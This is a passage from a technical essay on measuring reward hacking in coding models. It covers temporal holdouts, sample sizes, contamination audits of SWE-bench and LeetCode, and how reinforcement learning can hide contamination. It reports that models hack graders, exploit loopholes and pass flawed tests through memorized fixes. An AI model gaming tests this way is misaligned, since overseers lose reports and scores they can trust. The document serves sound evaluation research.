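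Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. Each system had tuned the model on its own past patients and tested it on later encounters, starting from the day the model went live. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported in its own tests. The score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one system to 37 at another, so a threshold chosen at one hospital could work badly elsewhere.

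The old version kept running in the background on the same patients, with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84. Easier patients therefore can't explain why the new version did better at every site, although local tuning may explain part of it. The control models that Zhang and Stadie used for coding problems serve the same purpose as the old version.

If a live alert prompts early treatment that prevents sepsis, the correct warning looks like a false alarm, a problem that a background score doesn't create. In this study, the rate of sepsis stayed close to its historical level after the new version went live, which suggests that any preventive effect was small.

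Measured accuracy also depends on whether researchers evaluate each patient once or each score separately. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version on 31,951 hospitalizations. The AUROC was 0.86 when they took each patient's highest score before sepsis began, as many studies do, but 0.62 when they counted every score separately.

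Hacking rates have the same ambiguity. If a model makes 16 independent attempts at each problem and hacks in 5% of them, it will hack at least once on about 56% of the problems, since 1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56. Both figures describe the same behaviour, so a comparison between two periods has to use the same one for both.

### Where the parallel stops

Testing on later patients mainly serves a different purpose from testing on later coding problems. A clinical model can't have memorized the outcomes of patients who weren't in its training data, so any drop in its score on them, apart from chance, reflects changes in the patients, in their care or in the way staff record it. The hospital wants to know about these changes because more will occur next year. A researcher testing a language model on later problems is trying to detect or avoid memorization, and changes in the problems make the results harder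 to interpret.

A clinical model that scores as well on later patients as on earlier ones is probably robust to whatever changed between the two periods. The same result can be uninformative for a language model on coding problems, because the later problems may be easier, which would mask any advantage from having memorized the earlier ones.

Researchers also have less choice of date with a language model. A hospital can split its records at any date that leaves enough patients on each side, because a clinical model is fitted only to the data researchers give it. For a language model, the earliest usable date is the training cutoff. If researchers split a collection of problems at an earlier date, the test half won't be entirely new to the model.

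Both questions arise when a hospital tests a language model on medical cases. Published case reports and exam questions may be in the pretraining data, but private patient records are much less likely to be. If the model does worse on recent published cases, it may have memorized the older ones, or medical practice may have changed. Using a later test period alone can't distinguish these explanations, for the same reason as with code.

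### Practices that carry over

Clinical researchers try to settle the design of a test before they see its results. Under the TRIPOD+AI statement, they should say where readers can find the study protocol and whether they registered the study. In Ötles and colleagues' monthly results, the live model did about as well as the year before, or better, in every month except March and May, so someone who chose the dates after seeing the results could have reported either a stable model or a failing one. A researcher who tries several split dates on coding problems and publishes the one with the largest drop makes the same mistake of choosing dates by their results.

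The TRIPOD+AI statement also recommends that researchers compare the case mix of the training and test data, meaning the distribution of important characteristics such as age or severity of illness. Ötles and colleagues compared their two test years in this way and found that 116 of the model's 8,070 input features (1.4%) differed significantly, most of them related to medications and locations within the hospital.

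For coding problems, the important characteristics include difficulty, topic and source. In an invented example, a model hacks in 2% of its attempts at easy problems and 30% of its attempts at hard ones, regardless of the problems' age. Its hacking rate is then 16% on an older set that is half easy and half hard, and 24.4% on a newer set that is 20% easy and 80% hard. The difference disappears if the researcher weights both sets to the same mix of easy and hard problems. The difficulty ratings should come from human contestants, because a model's own success rate would make memorized problems look easy.

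Reporting results for several periods instead of one also helps. Davis and colleagues tested models over nine years and found that errors grew over time in some models and stayed stable in others. A single later year could not have shown this. With coding problems, gradual change should shift results steadily over time, while memorization should cause an abrupt shift near the training cutoff. Comparing one old period with one new period can't distinguish these patterns.

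Each period needs enough cases, however. Steyerberg's simulations suggest that a reliable test of a clinical model needs at least 100 patients who have the outcome and 100 who don't. That figure isn't a rule for estimating a simple rate, but it shows why rare events require large samples. If a model hacks in 2% of attempts, a researcher needs about 5,000 attempts to see 100 hacks. With only ten hacks, the standard error is roughly a third of the estimated rate. Repeated attempts at the same problem also add less information than attempts at different ones.

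Finally, hospitals can run a model silently, as Ötles and colleagues did, by scoring patients as they arrive without letting the scores affect their care. The outcomes don't exist yet when the model makes its predictions, so they can't have leaked into its training. A silent run also exposes practical faults that a test on old records would miss. In their run, the data feed failed on 10 of the 356 days, and most of the largest differences between live and later scores involved patients whose stays included many of those days.

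Deployed models may also differ from the versions that researchers tested earlier. In *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality prediction model* (2026), the version that ran in a hospital's record system used 32 inputs and had an AUROC of 0.874, while a version with 58 inputs had an AUROC of 0.925.

The equivalent for a hacking test is to freeze the model, the prompt and the grader, then run them on each new problem soon after it comes out. The researcher should keep the results out of training and tuning until the test is over. If they use early results to adjust the prompt or decide when to stop, the test is no longer independent of its results, even though the later problems are still new to the model.

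## How is a temporal holdout built, and how long does it stay fresh?

A temporal holdout is a test set made only of problems first published after a stated date. The right date depends on the model. A problem published in May 2026 is new to a model trained in 2025, but a model trained in summer 2026 may have already seen it. Researchers therefore have to check whether each problem is eligible for each model.

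For a problem p, let a_p be the date on which the problem or its solution first became public, whichever came first. For a model m, let T_m be the latest date on which any stage of its training could have taken in new data. The problem is eligible for that model if

$$a_p > T_m$$

Both dates are harder to establish than they look.

### Dating a problem

LeetCode publishes the dates of its weekly contests, but not the release date of every problem. Xia and colleagues estimated the missing dates from the problem numbers and the known contest dates. These estimates are accurate enough to identify the season in which a problem was released, but a problem dated within a few days of a model's cutoff could belong on the other side of it.

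A software bug has at least a report date and a fix date, which may be years apart. In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) describe an automated system that turns bug reports and their fixes on GitHub into test tasks. They track both dates, and their leaderboard flags any result that includes a bug reported before the model's release. Using the report date is stricter. Using the fix date would allow some additional tasks, but the discussion under an old report may already describe the solution.

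Even an accurate date shows only when the text of a problem was published. If LeetCode published "median of three sorted arrays" tomorrow, the problem would have a new number and a new date, but a model could solve it by adapting what it remembers about the two-array version. Some reuse is harmless, since human programmers reuse methods too. But filtering by date doesn't remove semantic duplicates like those Spiesberger and colleagues found, so a researcher also has to search for older versions of each new problem.

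### Why a stated cutoff is not enough

OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 30 April 2026. The company's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that its web crawler collected material until about May 2026 and that the latest date for any of the training data is 6 August, 98 days after the stated cutoff.

These dates don't necessarily conflict. A knowledge cutoff usually marks where a model's general knowledge of the world ends, and developers may add data after that date for later training stages. Outsiders can't tell whether the August data includes coding problems, so for a holdout, T_m should be 6 August.

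A recent problem could also enter the training data without a web crawl. According to the disclosure, OpenAI may train on conversations from ChatGPT and from Codex, its coding agent, depending on users' privacy settings. Someone who pastes a contest problem into ChatGPT on the day of the contest could therefore add it to the training data. OpenAI also used private datasets from other companies and tasks written by its own staff and contractors. A problem could be in one of these collections before it becomes public, in which case a_p would be too late as well.

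### Safety margins and release dates

When a developer states only a cutoff, a researcher can add a safety margin of g days and accept a problem if

$$a_p > \text{stated cutoff} + g$$

Outsiders cannot calculate the right margin, g. For GPT-6 Astra, 90 days would have seemed generous but would have been eight days too short.

The model's release date is a safer choice, because a model can't have trained on problems that appeared after its release. Badertdinov and colleagues use this rule for their flags. It removes the need to trust a stated cutoff, but it also discards problems the model probably didn't train on. GPT-6 Astra went on the European market on 3 September 2026, 126 days after its stated cutoff. Xia and colleagues count about 350 new LeetCode problems a year, so the release-date rule discards about 120 LeetCode problems for this model.

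The rule works only for the version released on that date. Developers sometimes update a model without changing its name, and OpenAI's disclosure covers GPT-6 Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". Researchers should record which version they tested and check the dates again if the version changes.

Developers know when their own model's training ended, so they can write test problems any time after that date without leaving a safety margin. The 9 September change log entry in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) clarifies which alignment evaluations the company built after training. Outside researchers can do the same once they have downloaded a model's weights, since nobody else can update their copy.

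### How windows close

A problem that is eligible for one fixed version of a model stays eligible for that version, but it is no longer fresh for an update or successor trained on data that may include it. The test set itself doesn't change, so it can keep the label "contamination-free" long after the label has stopped being true for the models people test.

Xia and colleagues' test set has 256 LeetCode problems from July 2024 to March 2025. It was a reasonable temporal holdout for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For a model whose training data run past March 2025, the same split is only ID-disjoint. None of the 256 problems passes the release-date rule for Qwen3-4B, the model used in the loophole experiments.

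The table applies the rule to four test sets and three models. The cutoff for GPT-5.5 comes from Sulat, a third-party catalogue of models. For Claude Fable 5.2, the table uses the release date in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Versions 5 and 6 of *LiveCodeBench* also contain older problems, dating back to May 2023.

| Test set | Newest problems | GPT-5.5 (stated cutoff 1 December 2025) | GPT-6 Astra (data to 6 August 2026) | Claude Fable 5.2 (released 9 November 2026) |
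|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCodeDataset test set | March 2025 | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | Early 2025 | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Spring 2025 | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| SWE-rebench, March 2026 split | May 2026 | Open, by the stated cutoff | Closed | Closed |

"Closed" means that the training data may include the problems, not that they do.

The only open window in the table is slightly doubtful. The March 2026 split is the set of 110 tasks that Chen and colleagues used to check their disguised code. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*, a report on a trade site, describes a batch of the same size with tasks from March, April and part of May 2026. If GPT-5.5's training data ran 98 days past its stated cutoff, as GPT-6 Astra's did, it would extend to 9 March, and the model could have seen the earliest tasks in training.

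Very few new problems are available for testing the newest models. By early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had been out for less than four weeks. At its usual rate, LeetCode would have added about 25 problems in that time.

### Freshness against sample size

Xia and colleagues recommend testing on problems from the past 6 to 12 months to balance bias and variance. A longer period includes problems the model may have seen, and a shorter one leaves too few for a precise result. Their advice assumes that the model's training ended before that period began, so for a model released last month, most of the past six months can't be used.

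How much precision a researcher loses is easy to calculate. If a model hacks on a share p of n independent problems, with one attempt at each, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a measured rate of 17% on 110 problems, this gives 7 percentage points either way.

Rare hacks are a harder case, because the test may miss them altogether. If the true hacking rate is 2%, the chance of seeing no hacks on 110 problems is 0.98¹¹⁰, or about 11%. A researcher who sees none can't conclude that the rate is zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a result of zero would have only a 5% chance:

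$$(1-p)^{110} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/110} \approx 2.7\%$$

Dividing 3 by the number of problems gives nearly the same answer.

| Fresh problems | Example of a set this size | Margin at a measured 17% | Chance of no hacks if the true rate is 2% | Upper bound after no hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Under four weeks of LeetCode | ±15 points | 60% | 11.3% |
| 57 | SWE-rebench, February 2026 | ±10 points | 32% | 5.1% |
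| 110 | SWE-rebench, March 2026 split | ±7 points | 11% | 2.7% |
| 350 | A year of LeetCode | ±4 points | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Comparing hacking rates on two sets takes more problems than measuring the rate on one. With 110 old and 110 new problems and rates near 17%, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 percentage points, so a test of this size would often miss a moderate effect of memorization.

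Running the model several times on each problem helps less than one might hope. With k attempts at each of n problems, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

where ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same problem. Five attempts at 110 problems make 550 attempts, but if ρ is 0.5 they are worth only about 183 independent ones. The correlation can be much higher than that. In the February 2026 results on the leaderboard of SWE-rebench (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 solved 34 of the 57 tasks in all five runs and 17 in none of them, so its result varied on only six tasks.

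The leaderboard lists that model at 65.3% with a standard error of 0.66 points. An error that small can only reflect how much the average varies between runs on the same 57 tasks. The uncertainty from the choice of tasks is about 6 points, nine times as large, and is the relevant figure for estimating how a model behaves on new problems in general.

Using new problems for training as well as testing would avoid the effect of familiar training problems on how much hacking a model learns, but it requires many more new problems. Wong, Engels and Nanda used 1,230 medium and hard LeetCode problems in their 2026 loophole study, 238 of them for testing. If 350 new problems appear each year and about three quarters are medium or hard, as in Xia and colleagues' collection, gathering 1,230 would take more than four and a half years. By then, few people would still be interested in the model. Gathering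 only the test set would take about 11 months. Researchers can therefore usually get a fresh test set but not a fresh training set, unless they write or generate the problems themselves.

### How repeated use wears out a test set

A test set can lose its value even if nobody publishes it and no model trains on it. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a prompt meant to stop a model from hacking, and none of them works. Under every version, the model hacks on 17% of all possible problems, though on a different 17% each time. The team tests each version on the same 110 problems and keeps the one with the lowest measured hacking rate.

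By luck, some versions will do better than others on those 110 problems. The standard error is 3.6 points, so the lowest of 20 results will on average be about 10%. The team would then report that its prompt had cut hacking from 17% to 10%. Repeating the test wouldn't expose the mistake, because the chosen version does hack less on these problems. On a new set of problems, its rate would be about 17% again.

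Badertdinov and colleagues describe a similar risk in SWE-bench. Developers often tune the software around a model, such as its prompts and retry rules, on parts of that benchmark, so the resulting agents may perform better on it than on other bugs. Selecting problems by date doesn't prevent this, because the information reaches the agent through the developers' choices rather than the training data.

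In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a partial remedy called the reusable holdout. Researchers who use it never see the holdout directly. They send each question to a program that computes the answer on both the training data and the holdout. If the two answers roughly agree, the program returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. Otherwise, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added and counts it toward a fixed limit on such answers.

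The method suits large datasets in which the training data and the holdout come from the same population. With 110 problems, the noise could easily hide the effect being measured. Scores on old and new coding problems also tend to differ for the reasons given in earlier sections, and those differences would quickly use up the budget. A simpler practice is to tune on one set of fresh problems, keep a second set for a single final measurement, and report how many versions the team tried.

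### Rolling releases, private sets and delayed publication

A rolling benchmark replaces its problems as they age. SWE-rebench lets visitors choose a time window and marks in red the models released too late for it. It used to add a small batch of tasks each month, but according to AI-Radar it has moved to larger, less frequent batches, which makes results more precise but tasks less fresh. The tasks come from public GitHub projects, so their solutions are public from the start. Andriushchenko (2026) published 860 of them, ready to run, in *swe-rebench/swe-rebench-leaderboard* in June 2026. This lets other researchers check the results, but it also makes it easier for developers to train on the tasks.

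A private set can last longer. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) had working engineers write 100 change requests for 87 open-source projects, then released 24 and held back 76. Because the engineers wrote these requests for the benchmark, the reference solutions needn't be on GitHub. Readers can inspect the 24 public tasks to judge the quality of the rest. If later models did better on the public tasks than on the private ones, that would suggest contamination. The gap would have to be large, though, because with so few tasks the margin of error on the difference is about 17 points when pass rates are near 17%.

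Private test sets can also leak, because researchers usually access a closed model through its developer's servers, and every run sends the problems to a company that trains models. Whether the company may train on them depends on the product and the contract. Outsiders also have to trust the set's owner, who could choose tasks that favor a particular result.

Pigott chose the final 100 tasks because current leading models found them difficult. That makes the benchmark more useful for ranking models, but models tend to hack more on hard problems, so the hacking rate on this set would probably be higher than on ordinary work. The selection could also make later models look better than they are, because the set includes some tasks that earlier models failed partly by bad luck.

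Delayed publication combines some of the advantages of private and public problem sets. The researchers keep the problems private during the experiment, then release everything, including the model's answers. At the start, they can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the files, which readers can later use to check that nobody changed the problems. Delayed publication works only for newly written problems, because a bug fix on GitHub is already public. After publication, the set can no longer serve as a holdout for future models.

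For a single study of reward hacking, delaying publication of new problems seems the best of these choices, since the set has to stay fresh only until the study ends. A leaderboard that compares models over several years needs a rolling supply of new problems or a private set.

SWE-bench Verified shows how long a fully public test set may last. OpenAI published it in August 2024 and called it increasingly contaminated 18 months later, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). But the bugs and their fixes had been public for longer, so some models may have seen them before the benchmark existed.

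### What a date cannot control

A temporal holdout doesn't make old and new problems equally hard. On SWE-rebench, scores rose between two batches even though the models stayed the same. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 43.8% of the tasks in January 2026 and 57.4% in February, while Kimi K2.5 went from 37.9% to 58.5% and overtook it. The tasks had changed, but the team had also removed worked examples from the prompt, lifted an 80-step limit, and begun to supply the names of some functions that the tests call. The published scores don't show how much each change contributed.

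As in the clinical studies, a researcher should run old and new tasks with the same setup and either match them on difficulty or test an older model on both.

New tasks may also have worse tests than old ones, which matters especially for reward hacking. People checked the tasks in SWE-bench Verified by hand, but a rolling benchmark usually has to automate this check. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether a task's tests correctly verify the fix. It agreed with human annotators in 67% of cases, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. SWE-rebench warns that some of its problems may be poorly described or impossible to solve.

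In *EvilGenie*, agents hacked far more often when the tests rejected valid answers. If a researcher moves from hand-checked old tasks to automatically collected new ones, the hacking rate could rise because the new tests reject more valid answers, and it would look as though memorization had been hiding the hacks on the old tasks. Pigott's checks would help prevent this. Before release, the reference solution for each task must earn full marks and the untouched code must earn none. Nearly half of the tasks also come with alternative, lazy and adversarial solutions that the grader must classify correctly.

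Loopholes, like problems, can appear in training data. The one that Wong and colleagues studied has been public since December 2025, so later training data may describe it. A model trained on that data could exploit the loophole on a new problem without having discovered it. To measure whether a model finds a loophole by itself, a researcher would have to apply the eligibility rule to the grader as well as to the problems.

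## What can a contamination audit establish?

A contamination audit looks for direct evidence that a model has seen or memorized a problem, whereas a date can show only that the model might have seen it. Some audits search the training data. Others use the model's token probabilities, or only the text it writes, which is often all that outsiders can get from a closed model.

| What the auditor has | Typical audit | What a positive result supports | What a negative result supports |
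|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Search for the problem, its solution and close variants | The item was in the data, though the model may not remember it | The data held no copy in a form the search could recognize |
| Token probabilities | Check whether the model finds the exact text unusually easy to predict | The model probably trained on the text, if the comparison texts match it in date and style | Very little |
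| Text output | Ask for details that are hard to guess | The model has met the material | These prompts brought out no memory |

### Searching the training data

Most developers keep their training data private, so researchers usually search public collections instead. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined The Stack v2, a very large public collection of code for training language models, and found that it contained all 12 projects behind SWE-bench Verified and 78.9% of the benchmark's fixes.

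For a model trained on that collection, a match shows that the model was exposed to the fix, but not that it memorized the fix. Finding no match is weaker evidence that the model wasn't exposed, because a search for matching text misses reworded versions of a problem.

### How a membership test can mistake a date for exposure

Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest method uses the model's loss on the text:

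$$\text{loss}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token based on the ones before it. A model usually predicts a text better after training on it, so a low loss suggests exposure. A variant called Min-K% averages over only the least likely tokens, because an unseen text usually contains a few tokens with very low probability under the model.

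To decide what counts as a low loss, the auditor needs comparison texts that the model did not train on. Researchers often use texts published after the training cutoff. These differ from the audited texts in date as well as exposure, and an article about recent events may have a high loss simply because its names and vocabulary are new.

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) shows that classifiers that never use the language model can separate "seen" from "unseen" texts by telling older ones from newer ones. In *SoK* (2024), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues tried a classifier based only on word counts on six datasets that researchers had assembled after the models' release. It found strong differences between the two groups in all six, which undermines earlier claims of heavy memorization based on such data. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) likewise concludes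 that Min-K% had been detecting when texts were written rather than whether the model had seen them.

Someone auditing a model's memory of LeetCode would repeat this mistake by comparing problems from before and after the cutoff. The post-cutoff drop has the same difficulty, and access to token probabilities doesn't remove it. One safeguard is to train a simple classifier to tell the two groups of problems apart without using the model. If the classifier succeeds, a membership test that also separates the groups is little evidence that the model trained on the earlier problems.

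Membership tests are also weak on pretraining data when the seen and unseen texts come from the same period. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) gives two likely reasons. Models see most of their pretraining text only once, and unseen texts share many phrases with seen ones.

It can be especially hard to detect whether a model has seen a bug fix, because many fixes are tiny. One fix in SWE-bench Verified replaces the value 1 with the variable `right`, and probability-based methods give the code almost the same score before and after the change. When Wu and colleagues tried four such methods on this benchmark, the AUROC was close to 0.5, the level of guessing, so a negative result from these methods is no reason to call a problem unseen.

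### BenchChecker: find the project, then the fix

BenchChecker uses two checks that don't require token probabilities. It tests whether the model's outputs show knowledge of a software project, then checks whether the fix was still in that project's code at the model's training cutoff.

To test whether the target model has seen the project, BenchChecker looks for snippets that occur repeatedly in the project and contain a word that few other projects use. A small language model estimates how hard that word is to guess from the code before it. BenchChecker then gives the target model the code up to the word and collects possible continuations. If any of them reproduces the word exactly, the probe counts as a hit.

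Suppose a model that had never seen the project would still hit 10% of the time. In 20 probes, it would average two hits. If the target model gets six, the probability of doing at least that well by chance is

$$p = \sum_{i=6}^{20}\binom{20}{i}(0.1)^i(0.9)^{20-i} \approx 0.011$$

or about one in 90. BenchChecker also gives more weight to hits on rarer and less predictable words.

The calculation depends on the chance rate. Wu and colleagues found that a rate of about 8% worked best for Python but about 20% for Java, which is more repetitive. At 20%, six hits would be unremarkable (p = 0.20). The formula also assumes that the probes are independent. If the 20 probes were ten pairs that always hit or missed together, six hits at a 10% chance rate would have a p-value of 0.07. BenchChecker removes near-duplicate probes to reduce this problem.

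BenchChecker checks for the fix without using the model. It takes the last version of the project before the training cutoff, finds the code that corresponds to the fix, and measures how similar the two are. If the similarity is inconclusive, it puts the project's later code into the buggy version and runs the benchmark's tests. It counts the task as contaminated if the fix or equivalent code is present. The reasoning is that model developers usually collect recent versions of a project, so a fix that survived until the cutoff probably entered the training data.

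Wu and colleagues evaluated the method on three open models, StarCoder, StarCoder2 and CodeGen2, using The Stack v2 as the record of what the models had seen. The method's AUROC was around 0.9 across six benchmarks, and it falsely flagged about 10% of clean tasks or fewer. Some of the labels for StarCoder and CodeGen2 may be wrong, because both models came out in May 2023 and must have trained on earlier data than The Stack v2, which runs to September 2023.

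For closed models, the project test flagged every project in both benchmarks examined, which is plausible for such popular software. Whether an individual task counted as contaminated therefore depended only on the project's history and the model's cutoff. A flag means that the model knows the project and probably had the fix in its training data, but not that it can recall the fix. All ten leading submissions to SWE-bench Verified failed on 30 flagged tasks, most often because they looked for the bug in the wrong place.

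A "clean" label is even weaker evidence. BenchChecker counted 129 tasks as clean for GPT-4o and 174 for the newer Claude 4, although most of the fixes date from before 2023 and Claude 4 had at least as much opportunity to see them. The count rose because the projects had changed, so fewer of the original fixes remained in the code at the later cutoff. Claude 4's training data could still have included old copies, release notes and discussions of those fixes.

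### What happened to scores after filtering

Removing the flagged tasks lowered the overall scores of the ten leading submissions by 5% to 12% of their original values. The drop was larger on what Wu and colleagues call medium-difficulty tasks, which would take a programmer one to four hours. Every submission lost at least 20% of its original success rate on those tasks. On the medium tasks in the Java part of another benchmark, Multi-SWE-bench, the average loss was about 40%.

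These figures rest on few tasks. SWE-bench Verified has only 42 tasks in the one-to-four-hour group, of which 21 to 25 remained after filtering. An agent using ByteDance's Doubao-Seed solved 19 of 42 tasks before filtering and 9 of 25 after, a relative fall of 20% in its solve rate. If it had solved one more of the remaining tasks, the fall would have been 12%. The other submissions faced largely the same tasks, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

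The effect shrank over time. The best GPT-4 submission, using a model from March 2023, lost 42.5% of its overall score, while Doubao-Seed, from May 2025, lost 5.2%. Doubao-Seed's loss was the smallest among the six models from 2025. GPT-5, the most recent of the six, lost 10.3%.

The remaining tasks were also harder on average. For Doubao-Seed, the share of tasks rated as taking one to four hours rose from 8% to 14%. The last column below corrects for this by applying each model's success rates on clean tasks to the benchmark's original mix of difficulty.

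| Model | All 500 tasks | Clean tasks | Clean tasks, original difficulty mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 22.4% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 47.2% | 33.3% | 36.0% |
| Doubao-Seed (May 2025) | 78.8% | 74.7% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 71.8% | 64.4% | 67.7% |

With the correction, the relative loss is about 33% for GPT-4, 6% for GPT-5 and 2% for Doubao-Seed. The losses still decline across the three models, but they are smaller than without the correction.

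Wu and colleagues interpret the trend as a sign that newer models generalize better. They may be right, but the gap would also shrink if newer models had learned more about the supposedly clean tasks. An audit that misses some of the tasks a model already knows can't distinguish between these explanations.

### How OpenAI drew out remembered fixes

For its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for memorized information about each task. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, description, official fix and tests, and had 15 turns in which it could change its approach. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared. For the strongest cases, another judge checked whether GPT-5's questions had given the answer away. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the strong examples that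 the company published.

All three models reproduced a fix or exact details of a task description for at least some tasks. When prompted with one task's identifier, Gemini produced the corrected rule for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change. GPT-5.2 was given a fragment of another task's description, about what should happen when a username is missing. It supplied the exact condition from the fix, which also covers a missing password.

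The published example from Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker. The model quoted, word for word, several lines of code and a comment that the official fix deletes. Those lines were in the project before anyone fixed the bug, so every agent that attempts the task can read them. Quoting them shows that the model knew the project, but not necessarily the fix.

OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks with strong evidence of contamination, whereas Chen and colleagues did so for their expert-led probes. The audit shows that contamination affected models from three developers, but it does not show how much contamination raised their scores. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark because it believed that gains increasingly reflected exposure to the tasks, and because many of the tests were flawed.

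### Flawed tests are a separate problem

OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks, mostly because the tests required details or functions that the description didn't mention. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 did not solve consistently.

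Flawed tests lower scores by rejecting correct work, while contamination raises them. Contamination can also help a model pass flawed tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, including one whose tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description did not call for. The model's reasoning included the detail that this parameter had appeared around that version of Django. A pass on such a task is good evidence of memorization, much as a pass in *ImpossibleBench* is evidence of cheating.

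Flawed tests probably raise the hacking rate, and memorization probably lowers it. If a researcher removes flawed and contaminated tasks together, the two corrections may partly cancel out, and the change in the rate won't show how large either one was.

OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model recited a complete fix. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. That finding is about task quality and isn't evidence of contamination.

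### Comparing a model's answers

An auditor can also look for signs of memory in ordinary solutions. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, had Claude Opus 4.6 solve nine SWE-bench Verified tasks in five separate sessions each. The assumption is that a memorized fix will come out the same every time, while solutions that the model works out will vary. Song combines three measurements into a score:

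$$\text{contamination score} = 0.5\,g + 0.3\,(1-d) + 0.2\,(1-\sigma)$$

Here g is the average similarity to the official fix, d is how much the model's solutions differ from one another, and σ is the standard deviation of their similarity to the fix. For the username task, the five solutions were identical and g was 0.911, so the score was 0.5 × 0.911 + 0.3 + 0.2, or about 0.96. Song treats a score of 0.6 or more as a sign of contamination.

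The task that Claude Opus 4.5 had partly recited for OpenAI scored only 0.51. Opus 4.6 wrote five different solutions to it, so Song overturned the earlier label for that model. But variation doesn't rule out memorization, because a model may have memorized where a bug is and still write the fix differently each time. Identical answers don't prove memorization either when the fix is as small as the username fix, which changes one symbol in each of two lines.

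On another task, the model produced nearly the same wrong solution every time. Song suggests that it had memorized an alternative from an online discussion. A search for only the official fix would miss this kind of contamination.

Song reports perfect separation between contaminated and genuine solutions, with a p-value of 0.012. But the score itself determined which tasks went into each group, so the separation was partly a result of the grouping. The p-value is about 0.05 when the tasks are grouped by the labels chosen before the experiment. Nine tasks and one model are also too few to show how often the method would be wrong on other tasks or models.

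In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) compared passing solutions with reference solutions on test-writing tasks and on refactoring tasks, which reorganize code without changing what it does. They used Jaccard similarity, the number of added lines the two solutions share divided by the number of distinct added lines in the two combined. For refactoring, the average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. For test writing, the averages were between 0.08 and 0.11.

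The overlap in the refactoring figures is larger than the third to a half of added lines that Raghavendra and colleagues describe. If two solutions have the same number of lines and a Jaccard similarity of J, each shares 2J/(1+J) of its lines with the other, which gives 68% for Opus 4.6 and 52% for GPT-5.4. Much of this overlap may not come from contamination, since refactoring often moves existing code.

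An average similarity score can also hide a minority of copied answers. If 15% of solutions were exact copies and the rest averaged 0.235, the overall average would still be 0.35. Raghavendra and colleagues say the distribution doesn't fit verbatim copying, but their tables give only averages. They accept that the screen can't prove there was no contamination.

Developers run similar screens on their own models. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said that its screens had flagged some SWE-bench problems for signs of memorization, and that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 held when those problems were excluded. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, a blog post, points out that Anthropic still reported 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro without saying which problems it had flagged or what the filtered score was. A stable lead supports the ranking of the two models, but it doesn't show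 that the 64.3% score is accurate.

### Canary strings need cooperation

A canary string is a long random code that the creators of a benchmark put in its files. Developers can search their training data for the string and discard any document that contains it. If a model can complete a canary that nobody could guess, its training data almost certainly included the string. That doesn't show which test problems, if any, the data included, because people may copy the string into other documents.

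A canary string protects a benchmark only if developers search their training data for it and remove the documents that contain it. OpenAI's audit recommends doing this filtering strictly and password-protecting published benchmarks. Even careful developers will miss copies of a problem that have lost the string. The solutions to the median problem that people posted in 2007 and 2014 never had one, and neither did most bug fixes on GitHub. So a model's failure to reproduce a canary string is poor evidence that it hasn't seen the problems.

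### Can reinforcement learning hide the traces?

Audits of models used in hacking experiments are also harder because GRPO can hide contamination. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* found that GRPO can do this without making the model forget the leaked data, whereas more fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the contamination.

Clipping appears to cause the loss of detectability, most of which disappeared when the researchers removed clipping. They think clipping changes which successful answers influence training and makes the model's confidence on seen and unseen problems more alike. Many other reinforcement learning methods use clipping, so the effect may be common.

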